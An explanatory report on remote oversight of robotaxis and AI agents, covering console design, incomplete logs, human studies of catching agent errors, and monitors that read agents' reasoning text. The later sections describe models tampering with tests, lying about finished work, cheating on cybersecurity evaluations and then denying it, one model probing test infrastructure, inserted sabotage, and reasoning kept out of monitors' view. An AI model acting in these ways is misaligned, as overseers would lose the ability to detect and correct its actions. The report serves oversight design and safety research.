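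AI agents that ask for approval could overload their overseers in the same way. If a bank changes its login page, all the agents that pay bills may ask for help within a minute of each other. Software could group identical questions so one answer covers them all, as Waymo's regional marking does.

### What companies disclose

All seven companies refused to tell Senator Markey how often their assistants step in. That figure would help regulators judge how large a queue a power cut might cause. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives said the company had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. They would not give the ratio of assistants to cars or say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic.

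Half of Waymo's assistants work overseas and need a driving licence from the country they work in, not an American one. Markey's office considers this a safety risk because traffic rules differ. No other company in the inquiry uses overseas staff. The risk seems real but hard to measure. Having staff in several places also protects the company against a local disaster, since a power cut in San Francisco doesn't affect an office in the Philippines.

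No federal standard covers the training of remote assistants, their number or the delay on the connection. But a California law, AB 1777, includes rules on how robotaxi companies deal with emergency crews and keep cars away from emergency scenes. According to a supervisor at the March hearing, the law requires companies to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds. A company that meets this limit on a normal day might still miss it during a power cut, unless it has spare staff who can join at short notice.

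### What delay does to control

Video takes time to reach a remote driver, and the driver's command takes time to travel back. The table doubles the one-way delays that companies reported to Markey's office, except for Motional, which reported each direction separately. The last column shows how far a car travels during the round-trip delay at 25 mph (40 km/h), not counting the driver's reaction time.

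| Company | Reported one-way delay | Round trip | Distance at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, average | 100–140 ms | 200–280 ms | 2.2–3.1 m |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | 300 ms | 3.4 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back | 380 ms | 4.2 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 400 ms | 4.5 m |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 ms | 500 ms | 5.6 m |
| Zoox, worst case | 333 ms | 666 ms | 7.4 m |
| May Mobility, worst case | 500 ms | 1,000 ms | 11.2 m |

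Aurora and Tesla gave no figures for delay. Tesla's delay matters most because it is the company whose staff can drive cars remotely. At its limit of 10 mph, a car travels 1.3 metres during a round-trip delay of 300 milliseconds.

Delay also makes steering unstable. Suppose that a remote driver steers back towards the middle of the lane at a speed proportional to the error: k metres per second for each metre off centre. The driver acts on a position that is τ seconds old. If y is the car's distance from the middle:

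rate of change of y at time t = −k × y(t − τ)

The car returns smoothly if kτ, the sharpness of the driver's corrections multiplied by the total delay, is at most 1/e (about 0.37). Above that it overshoots, and above π/2 (about 1.57) each swing is larger than the last. With a human reaction time of 0.3 seconds and no delay on the link, k can be up to 1.2 before the car overshoots. A round trip of 0.3 seconds doubles τ and halves the limit to 0.6, so the driver has to correct half as sharply. Drivers who don't adapt start to weave, which is similar to the unstable corrections that the NRC found in its review of delayed controls. Markey's office cites a 2019 paper by Neumeier and colleagues as evidence that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

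A quarter-second delay on the link matters much less when a remote assistant is advising a stationary car. The assistant may need ten seconds to understand the scene, and a pedestrian can walk 14 metres in that time. The total time the decision takes matters more than the link delay, so the car should check the road again before it acts on the assistant's answer.

The companies told Markey's office that their cars do this and ignore dangerous advice, but one incident casts doubt on that. The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection was to blame. A normal delay probably doesn't explain the error, because a bus's stop sign usually stays out for much longer than a quarter of a second. A wrong judgment by the assistant or a badly outdated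 picture seems more likely.

### Predictive displays

The predictive displays that the NRC suggests for slow controls could also help a remote driver by showing where the car should be by now. The software takes the last known position and adds the movement that the driver's recent commands should have caused. It can draw the result as an outline ahead of the car in the delayed video. At 10 mph with a half-second round-trip delay, the outline would be 2.2 metres ahead.

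This is dead reckoning, the method that misled the officers of the Royal Majesty, used here for half a second rather than 33 hours. It predicts the car's own movement well, because the software has the car's driving commands, but it predicts other people's movement much less well. Someone who can move at up to 2 metres a second could be anywhere within a metre of their last position after half a second, so the display should draw a circle around that position instead of a predicted point.

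Prediction can also hide a failure. If the video freezes, the predicted outline may keep moving along the street, making the feed appear live, as the moving paper did in FirstEnergy's control room. The software should therefore stop predicting when the newest picture is too old, and display the reason.

### Keeping a weak video link usable

When a link gets slower, the software has to drop some of the video. Take a camera that sends 1920 × 1080 pixels 30 times a second. At a tenth of a bit per pixel after compression, it needs 6.2 megabits a second. If the link can carry only a quarter of that, the software could halve the width and height of the picture, or keep its size and send 7.5 frames a second. (The second option saves less than the arithmetic suggests, because frames further apart differ more and are harder to compress.)

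| Choice | Car's movement between frames at 25 mph | Width of a person 30 m away |
|---|---|---|
| Full video | 0.4 m | 16 pixels |
| Half the width and height | 0.4 m | 8 pixels |
| A quarter of the frames | 1.5 m | 16 pixels |

The widths assume a person half a metre wide and a camera with a 90-degree view. A remote driver should usually give up resolution first, because a lower frame rate adds to the delay and makes the car's movement harder to follow. An assistant helping a stationary car should usually give up frame rate instead, because the question may depend on a small detail such as a road sign. But if a police officer is directing traffic by hand, the assistant needs enough frames to follow the gestures. The screen could offer a switch between "sharp" and "smooth". These recommendations are based on the arithmetic and the tasks, and would need testing with real assistants.

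Another method is to keep one region of the picture sharp. If a quarter of the picture stays at full resolution and the rest drops to half the width and height, the video needs about 44% of the original data (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.25). The difficulty is choosing the region. After the Cruise crash, software that had classified the crash as a side impact might well have sharpened the wrong part of the scene, while the woman's legs were visible in the wide-angle left camera. After a collision, it is safer to send video from every camera at low resolution and let the remote assistant choose what to sharpen.

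A frozen picture is especially dangerous at a dark intersection, where a live picture may also show no movement for several seconds. The picture therefore needs an age label, like any other data that can go stale. The assistant's answer can also include the time of the last picture on the screen, so that the car can reject a "go" based on a picture from, say, ten seconds earlier, even if the assistant missed the warning.

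### When stopping causes harm

Several companies told Markey's office that a car that can't reach its assistants in time goes into a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling over. The name is misleading because, as Koopman points out, the industry defines the condition as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not necessarily to a minimum. The Cruise car was pulling over when it dragged the woman.

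A car should not always stay where it is when its overseer can't see. Staying put would have been right for the Cruise car, but it was wrong for Waymo's cars, which did stop and stay where they were. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not has failed to reach a minimal risk condition, and he wants the industry's definition to reflect this.

A car that hasn't heard from its overseer has to weigh the danger of moving against the cost of waiting. Let p be the chance that moving now injures someone, H the harm of an injury, c the cost of blocking the road for a minute and T the number of minutes until a person can answer. Waiting is better if:

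p × H > c × T

Suppose one serious injury is as bad as 100,000 minutes of a blocked lane. Waiting ten seconds is then worthwhile if moving the car has more than a 1 in 600,000 chance of seriously injuring someone. For a 30-minute wait, the chance has to be above about 1 in 3,300. If the car is blocking an ambulance for those 30 minutes and each minute is 100 times as bad, the chance has to be above about 1 in 33. These values are invented, and people will disagree about them, but the conclusions for the two cases don't depend on the exact figures.

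The Cruise car should have waited after hitting a person, because moving had a high chance of hurting someone and an assistant was only seconds away. Koopman suspects that complaints about robotaxis blocking traffic had pushed the designers towards having the car move quickly. Moving is much less dangerous at a dark traffic light with a clear view. A short wait is still reasonable there, but Waymo's cars had no fixed limit on it. According to the company, they wait until an assistant responds.

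A designer could limit how long the car waits for remote staff to answer each kind of question. If the limit expires at a dark traffic light, the car could treat the intersection as a four-way stop and cross if its own sensors show a clear road, and otherwise pull out of traffic. After a collision, the car should wait without a time limit until a person has checked around and under it. These rules work only if the software correctly identifies the situation, which the Cruise software did not do, so the software should treat any unexplained contact or wheel slip as a collision.

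The company also has to decide when to stop the whole fleet. In the queue above, withdrawing a quarter of the cars would cut requests from 12 to 9 a minute, which ten assistants could handle. Waymo suspended its service almost an hour after the surge began, partly to let passengers finish their trips and partly because the power company had been too optimistic about when power would return. An earlier, partial withdrawal might have avoided most of the queue, but some passengers would have lost their rides and the cars would have needed somewhere to go. Waymo's own facilities had also lost power, and Waymo had been calling some cars back since about 3 pm.

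If a car is still in the way, people standing next to it can often see what the remote staff can't. Emergency workers moved at least two Waymo cars by hand that day. City officials and Waymo agree that this should not be routine, because it takes crews away from emergencies. As a last resort, though, crews can do it without a working phone network or an available remote assistant, as long as they know how to move the car without calling the hotline.

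## Consoles for supervising AI agents when the record is incomplete

The overseer of a software agent can't walk up to it and look at it, as emergency crews in San Francisco could with a stalled Waymo car. The overseer depends instead on a console and on the records that other systems keep of the agent's actions.

### What the console shows

In 2026 a console typically combines a plan, a trace, summaries, approval requests, cost figures and alerts. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a good example, Magentic-UI, Microsoft's research tool for agents that use a web browser. The agent proposes a plan, which the user can edit. While the agent works, the screen lists each action with the reason for it, groups the actions under short summaries, and shows the live browser alongside earlier screenshots. The agent asks for approval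 before an action it can't undo, and finishes with a summary and an answer.

Companies can also collect data from all their agents in one place. *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, a help page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists the data available to customers. For each request to a model, this includes the amount of text processed, the estimated cost, the duration and any errors. For each use of a tool, it includes whether a person approved or rejected it, or existing permissions let it run automatically.

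People who run several agents at once need an overview. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who usually ran about three and sometimes failed to notice that one was waiting for an answer. The researchers then built a dashboard that shows each agent's task as a card, which is blue while the agent works, blinks yellow when it needs an answer and turns green when it reports that it has finished. A model writes a one-line summary for each card, and the dashboard updates from the logs about every 2.5 seconds. In a test, 16 developers each completed an average of 5.7 of 6 short programming tasks with the dashboard and 4.2 without it. But they did not feel significantly more in control of the agents or more successful at redirecting them.

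Overviews are necessary because agents write faster than people read. Long and colleagues cite measurements of 34 to 47 tokens (short pieces of text) a second for coding agents and about 5.3 for an adult reader. Three agents writing continuously would produce about 20 times as much text as their overseer could read.

### Gaps in a working record

Summaries leave things out by design, and the logs they are based on can too. Niemi, writing for the data company Elastic, notes that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, exports monitoring data only if the organisation turns this on. Even then, the export omits the text of users' prompts and the details passed to each tool by default. An overseer could see that a tool ran successfully but not what the agent did with it.

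Steps can also go missing from the record when an agent hands part of its work to a second agent. Anthropic offers tracing, still in beta, that places the second agent's steps under the first agent's so that the overseer can follow the whole chain. Screenshots can be incomplete too. Magentic-UI sometimes captured a page before it had loaded, or quoted text from further down the page than the screenshot reached.

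An agent can also lose information when its software shortens its context, the text the model can take into account at one time. In a long task, the software may replace the oldest part with a summary that omits a condition the user set at the start. The condition is still in the complete log, so an overseer reading the log may assume that the agent is still following it. The console should therefore mark where the context was shortened and show the summary the agent is now working from.

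An agent's assumptions are the hardest to record because they aren't actions. If an agent can't find a price and uses an estimate, the trace may list only the search and the calculation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "observability debt" for cases in which the record lacks the links between steps that someone needs to diagnose a fault.

An alarm for broken feeds would not detect these gaps, because none of them is a malfunction. A console can still show what kind of record it is displaying, for example "summary of 46 actions, tool details not recorded", using the same sort of data-quality labels as control rooms.

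### Three studies of finding errors in traces

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how well people find an agent's mistakes in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together got the wrong result in one of nine attempts to add a pizza to a shopping cart, five of ten to collect tuna recipes, and ten of twelve to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded three items added to the cart but the browser showed two, and the participant believed the log.

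The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps. A text with citations explained the answer and linked to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements that the answer had to meet, with a tick for each one met, and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants had to judge whether the agent's answer was right:

| Summary | Correct judgement when the answer was wrong | Correct judgement when it was right | Average time |
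|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Six of the 12 participants justified accepting a wrong answer by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart may have encouraged this because it showed little besides the process. An agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong number from a page. A reader who would have taken the same steps has little reason to check that number. The figures are only suggestive because each summary came with a different set of three tasks, and some tasks may have been harder than others.

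The third study used new participants and balanced the tasks. Its display combined the full trace with the specification, and linked each requirement to the evidence in the trace. Each participant judged four answers with this display and four with the old one, half of them wrong. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the old. The averages that the researchers report are enough to work out the counts behind these percentages:

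| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that participants accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answers that participants rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The new display helped people find errors faster, but they missed just as many. With the old display, people were noticeably less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than a right one, which was a useful warning sign. With the new display, they were about equally confident in both cases.

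The ticks may be one reason. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met also got a tick. A participant who compared the tick with the account found that they agreed, much as the Royal Majesty's two position estimates did, but this agreement could not expose an error in the account. The study is small, and the size of the confidence effect is very uncertain.

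### Reading speed, habits and hidden choices

Better layout helps people find information. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested a console that shows an agent's work as a list of events, a timeline, a terminal view and a record of model calls. Eight people answered questions about two traces, one in AgentGUI and one in the standard dashboard for the same agent. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard. They answered 93% correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard, though one very low dashboard score accounts for part of the accuracy gap. The questions were about facts such as how long a step took or which files the agent produced, but oversight also requires judging whether the agent did the right thing.

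Developers seem to rarely read traces. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it and reviewed the result. Few watched the agent while it worked, and those who did mostly skimmed. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a task that took unusually long.

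When reviewing, the developers often treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Some trusted an answer more if two different agents agreed on it. These shortcuts save a lot of time, but each uses something else in place of a record of what happened. A plan, for example, is written before the work, so it can't show where the agent departed from it. Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and most gave their agents small tasks, so people who supervise longer tasks may well work differently.

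An organisation could have another AI model read the record and list the choices that a person should check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a test of such monitors called AgentMonBench, with three sets of 100 software examples:

- In the first set, the researchers deleted conditions from the instructions, and the monitor had to find where the software had settled the matter without the user.
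- In the second, they changed what the software did in ways that its existing tests did not catch. For example, a program that should count only exact matches might also count similar answers.
- In the third, they took real sessions in which the user later objected to something the agent had done. The monitor saw only the part before the objection and had to identify the choice.

In the third set, the eight models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions when they worked from the original record, and in 37% to 61% when software first sorted the record into linked actions and results. Three of the models did worse on longer sessions, averaging 67% on the shortest third and 42% on the longest third with the original record. An overseer therefore can't assume that a short list of flagged choices is complete, especially after a long task.

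Sun and colleagues also describe a case that resembles a frozen sensor. An agent's checks of a connection to an outside service passed only because the software reused a stored reply instead of contacting the service. A monitor using their method found no live request in the records and told the user that the connection remained unverified.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies deliberately removed or corrupted a feed to see how overseers would cope. The wrong shopping-cart log was an accident that affected one participant. The two interfaces in the AgentGUI study offered the same categories of information. Dhanorkar and colleagues held interviews. AgentMonBench deleted text from the agent's instructions but left the monitor's record intact, and it tested AI models, not people. How well people can supervise AI agents after a feed fails is therefore untested, and it is the central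 question for anyone designing a backup display.

In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) studied handovers, in which one person leaves a task half finished and another takes over. For 13 half-finished tasks in a simulated environment, they compared reports based on system records, on the departing person's notes, and on both. Reports that used both sources preserved more useful information than reports that used only one. Software that matched the sources fact by fact, and recorded where each fact came from, passed on much less false information than a language model that summarised both. The researchers scored the reports without giving them to anyone taking over a task, so the results support keeping several sources but do not show that people work better with them.

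An experiment to test directly whether a label such as "log stopped at 14:10" helps people catch faults would have to be larger than most of the studies above. If the label raised the share of faults caught from 40% to 60%, researchers would need about 95 independent judgements with the label and 95 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. The third Microsoft study had 48 judgements for each display, and they were not fully independent because each person made several.

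### If people miss errors anyway

There is fairly strong evidence that people oversee AI agents badly even when every feed works, so a sceptic could say that backup displays are hardly worth building. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people a coding agent and six short programming tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the supplied tests did not catch. Participants had the requirements and the code, could run their own tests and could question the agent. They fixed 28 of 71 such faults. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

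Warnings don't always help. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice sabotage that an agent had inserted into its code. Even when a monitor warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code. People may not read another panel on the console either.

The sceptic is probably right about panels that only add text, as the third Microsoft study suggests. But a stopped log is much easier to detect than a subtle programming fault. Heartbeats and test records can expose a stopped log even if the overseer is inattentive and unskilled. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people readily identified the faulty code when a test visibly failed.

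The results for the hidden faults also suggest that people fix more faults when they see evidence of them. Participants ran a check that exposed the fault in 35 of the 71 cases, and they fixed 26 of those. They fixed only two of the other 36. Part of this difference must come from skill, because advanced programmers caught 57% of the faults and beginners 17%. But a console that automatically compares an agent's report of a payment with the bank's record gives even a beginner the evidence that exposes a fault.

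The effect of a visible failure may not last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a task with a failed test, but only one of 11 when a task without any fault came in between. The second group had only six people, so the drop is tentative. Still, a console shouldn't rely on a warning to keep people alert. It can also hold risky actions until someone approves them, which protects the organisation even if the overseer is looking elsewhere. But holds have to be rare, or people will approve them out of habit.

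### An illustration: the agent's log stops

The example below is an illustration with invented figures. The office worker's console has four feeds for the invoice agent:

- the messages that the agent writes to the worker
- the action log that the agent's own software keeps
- the log kept by the systems the agent acts on, here the bank and the accounting software
- resource meters from the company that runs the AI model, showing model calls and cost.

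The action log stops at 14:10. At 14:16 the panels should look something like this:

| Feed | What the panel should say |
|---|---|
| Agent's messages | "Live. 14:15: invoice 215 paid. This is the agent's own account. No action log to check it against since 14:10." |
| Agent's action log | "STOPPED. Nothing received for 6 minutes. Last record: no. 412, opened invoice 214." |
| Bank and accounting log | "Live, last test 14:15. Two payments since 14:10: $1,840 for invoice 214 and $620 for invoice 215. Both match the invoices." |
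| Resource meters | "Live. 9 model calls in the last minute, usual range 6 to 12. Cost today $14.20." |

Anything the console calculates from the action log has to change too. The error count should read "0 at 14:10, unknown since", and the one-line summary should show the same time. If the agent's overall tile was green, it should now read "Running, partly visible".

The two independent feeds help the worker work out what has failed:

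| Bank and accounting log | Resource meters | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New payments | Normal | The agent is working and its log has failed |
| Live, but no payments | Normal or high | The agent is stuck, or is doing something these systems don't record |
| Live, but no payments | No model calls | The agent has crashed or finished |
| Also stopped | Also stopped | A shared fault, perhaps in the network or the console itself |

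The first row fits the readings at 14:16. In the last row, the worker can't tell what the agent is doing and should block its payments through the bank.

With only the action log missing, the worker can still answer several questions:

| Question | Can the worker answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is the agent running? | Yes, from the meters and the bank |
| How much money has moved, and to whom? | Yes, from the bank |
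| Do the payments match the invoices? | Yes, by comparing the bank with the accounting software |
| What is the agent doing now, and why? | Only from the agent's own messages |
| Has it tried something that failed? | Only if the attempt reached the bank or the accounting software |
| Has it acted somewhere without a feed, such as email? | No |

The agent's messages are a weak replacement for the log because, if the agent has misunderstood its task, its messages may contain the same mistake. They are still useful as a list of claims for the worker to check against the bank.

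An action can reasonably continue if a working feed would show it and the possible loss is small. Other actions should wait. The agent can keep reading invoices, drafting entries in the accounting software, and making repeat payments to known suppliers below a preset limit. If it pays 20 invoices an hour and the worker checks the bank's list every 15 minutes, about five payments go out between checks, so a limit of $1,000 per payment puts up to about $5,000 at risk. If that is too much, the company can lower the limit or the worker can check more often.

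Other actions should wait for approval:

- payments to new suppliers, to changed account numbers or above the limit, because the money may be impossible to recover
- deleting or overwriting records, which could destroy the evidence the worker still has
- emails to suppliers, because no working feed shows them
- starting other agents, because their steps would normally appear in the missing log
- changes to the agent's own permissions or logging.

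If the last record before the gap shows the agent changing its logging settings, the worker should stop the agent completely until someone has found out why it changed them.

An approval request has to contain evidence that doesn't come from the agent. If the agent wants to pay a supplier through a new account, the request should show the new account number beside the one in the accounting software and note that the action log is missing. The worker can then call the supplier at a phone number already on file. The bank or the payment software should hold the payment until the worker approves it, so that the hold doesn't depend on the agent's computer.

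The log resumes at 14:40 with record 498, and the panel should keep showing that records 413 to 497 are missing. The feed's return doesn't mean that all is well, just as the return of flight 447's guidance bars didn't. The holds should stay in place until someone has checked every payment made during the gap and looked for emails and deleted files that the bank's log would not show.

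## Losing the reasoning text: what monitors can still detect

When the invoice agent's action log stopped, the console could show the office worker that it had stopped. But a company with hundreds of agents can't have people read every log, so it uses monitors, and a monitor can lose part of its input without any change on the worker's screen. AI companies, outside evaluators and governments already use AI models as monitors, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) by METR, a group that tests AI models. These monitors typically read an agent's actions and its reasoning text, also called the chain of thought, which some models write before they answer or act.

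At OpenAI, a monitor's warning goes to staff who can investigate. If they can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule is cautious, but it only helps if the warning reaches staff.

Suppose that a company's agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day and do something wrong in ten of them. The monitor wrongly flags 2% of the good tasks. It catches nine of the ten bad ones when it can read the reasoning text and five when it can't:

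| | With reasoning text | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad tasks flagged | 9 | 5 |
| Good tasks flagged by mistake | 20 | 20 |
| Flags on the worker's screen | 29 | 25 |
| Bad tasks missed | 1 | 5 |

In this invented example, the loss is hard to notice because the worker sees four fewer flags, which looks like a slightly quieter day, even though five times as many bad tasks get through.

### Monitors with half the record

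Researchers have tested AI monitors with some feeds removed, but they have not yet done this with human overseers. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking monitor the same records while seeing only the actions (tool uses, their results and the final answer), only the reasoning text, or everything.

To score the monitor, the researchers had to know the truth without relying on the reasoning text. Their 13 evaluations use three methods:

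- Changing the question. The researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is D. The monitor has to say whether the hint influenced the model. If the model picks D 25% of the time without the hint and 85% with it, the hint must explain at least 60 of the 85 points, or 71% of the D answers. The monitor gets full marks for detection if it flags at least that share.
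- Setting problems with few solutions. One physics question asks for the speed of a short-lived particle, and the model almost certainly needs relativity to get it right. When the answer is correct, the monitor has to find a valid method in the record.
- Setting impossible tasks. If a program can't meet its requirements but passes the tests anyway, the model must have tampered with the tests, and the monitor should notice.

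The score is the share of bad runs the monitor flags multiplied by the share of good runs it leaves alone. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. The researchers chose this measure because some models misbehave more often than others. A monitor that is right about 99% of bad runs and 99% of good runs scores 0.98 however often the model misbehaves, but the share of its flags that are correct falls from 99% when half the runs are bad to 50% when one run in a hundred is bad.

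Monitors that saw only actions did moderately well, those that saw only the reasoning text did significantly better, and those that saw everything did best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception, because its actions were relatively informative and its reasoning text was the least informative of all the models tested. Longer reasoning text was generally easier to monitor. The monitor missed real cases when the agent's tools had failed and the agent only had to lie about having finished, which probably takes no written reasoning.

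All the monitors in this study were OpenAI models, which may have skewed the results in favor of OpenAI's other models. However, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap, with action-only monitoring again much weaker, in openly available models that process each piece of text several times before writing the next. In several examples, more processing shortened the final answer and removed its explanation, but the explanation stayed in the reasoning text.

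In both studies, the models still wrote their reasoning, but the researchers hid it from the monitor. A model that writes no reasoning might act differently, so the action-only score is an estimate of what a monitor could still detect in that case.

How much monitors can still detect without the reasoning text depends on the task. Taylor (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), calls action-only monitoring a floor that works where harmful actions are obviously incriminating. If the invoice agent pays an account that belongs to no supplier, the payment itself is the evidence. If it pays one supplier early and another late, the payments look ordinary, and only the agent's reasoning could show that something is wrong.

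### A weakening channel

Guan and colleagues (2025) followed two of OpenAI's large training runs that used reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. They found that monitorability fell considerably in the middle of one run, but that the training did little harm to it overall.

OpenAI's outlook was worse eleven months later. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Jeffrey Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied two indirect measures of monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how well it can control what its reasoning text contains. Models get better at unwritten reasoning as their perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Developers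 want low perplexity because it makes models more capable, so ordinary progress also makes models better at reasoning out of view. Some architecture changes also improve unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase control over the reasoning text. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning text as they grow more intelligent.

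*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by UK AISI, a government body that tests models before release, also reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Some are weakening faster than UK AISI anticipated, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. Earlier models managed problems of about six minutes at most, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

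Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, concedes that stronger models do more reasoning that never appears in the text, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. He argues that monitors can still help track specific kinds of misbehaviour if companies make them more capable as the models grow. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at misbehaviour. But he expects reasoning-text monitoring to lose most of its value soon in the cases that matter most.

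Evidence from Guan and colleagues complicates Kaplan's proposal. A weak monitor did better with more computing time, and it improved faster when it could also read the reasoning text. Stronger monitors would therefore probably help, but each improvement would help less as the text disappears.

### Three kinds of missing reasoning

An empty reasoning panel, or one with a tidy paragraph in it, can have several explanations, and the overseer needs to know which applies.

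Reasoning text may be missing because the model wrote none, in which case the data feed hasn't failed. The Stack reported that OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra produces "empty or nearly empty" reasoning text more often than before.

The provider may have withheld or summarised the reasoning text. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the documentation of several companies in May 2026. OpenAI gave its customers summaries and a count of reasoning tokens (short pieces of text that models produce). Anthropic offered full text or summaries, but some of its newest models omitted the text by default. The provider's own monitors may still read the full text, so a customer with an empty panel may know less than the provider.

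Finally, even complete reasoning text may not reflect what drove the action. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates questions about which steps a model took from questions about what influenced it. The invoice agent's text could list every step of matching an invoice to an order but omit that a line in the supplier's email had led it to pay early. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can follow the text, which it treats as a separate question from whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning.

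A console could distinguish the cases like this:

| Condition | What the console receives | Possible label |
|---|---|---|
| None produced | No text, and a count of 0 reasoning tokens | "No reasoning written for this step" |
| Withheld or summarised | A summary or no text, and a count of, say, 2,400 | "Reasoning exists. Provider shows a summary only" |
| Produced, but possibly not what drove the action | Full text | "The model's own account. Not verified" |

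Without the token count, the first two conditions can look identical. If the count is 2,400 and the text is missing although the account is set to show it, the feed has probably failed. The count can't be used to check whether a complete text is accurate, so the third label has to appear on every complete text.

These labels describe a single step, but an organisation also needs to know whether the channel as a whole is getting worse. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the properties oversight depends on. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes treating monitoring as a chain of five conditions with an indicator for each. If several indicators show trouble at once, the earliest failed condition in the chain is where monitoring first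 failed.

Guan and colleagues tested whether their evaluations could detect when a model's reasoning becomes less informative. They trained a small model to write generally uninformative reasoning, and its scores fell sharply. When they discouraged the model from mentioning only three specific topics, scores dropped in just one of the 13 evaluations. A company that tests its monitors on one kind of task could easily miss a partial loss of informative reasoning.

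### Possible substitutes

Logs from outside systems are the most independent substitute for the reasoning text, because neither the model nor the agent's software writes them. In UK AISI's 2026 cybersecurity tests, every model tried to cheat, and the Institute treats its monitor's count of the attempts as a lower bound. UK AISI reports that one model tried to reach the Institute's test infrastructure from an outside service, which set off a security alert in the Institute's systems. That alert did not depend on anything the model had written. However, outside logs cover only systems that keep them, and they record what happened but not why.

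A monitor can also ask the agent follow-up questions. Guan and colleagues found, in what they call a preliminary result, that this substantially improved monitorability in many of their tests when the monitor could read the reasoning the agent wrote while answering. But *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that, in the cheating tests, models admitted their wrongdoing less than half the time when asked. A customer who receives only the agent's answer is probably closer to the situation in the cheating tests. Follow-up questions are also the least independent substitute for the reasoning text, because the agent answers them itself.

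Monitors can still read the model's internal activity, which doesn't depend on the model's own account of its reasoning. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which multiplies each of the model's internal values by a fixed weight, adds the results and raises a flag if the total passes a threshold. Developers find the weights by training the probe on examples of the behaviour they want to detect. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI uses probes as the first of several layers, before other models review the reasoning and tool use.

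Probes work without the reasoning text, but they share some of its weaknesses. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that training a model to write more informative reasoning also made probes better at predicting its behaviour, so probes and the text may not be fully independent. A probe is also likely to miss behaviour unlike its training examples. Using one requires access to the model's internal values, which most companies that rent a model from a provider do not have.

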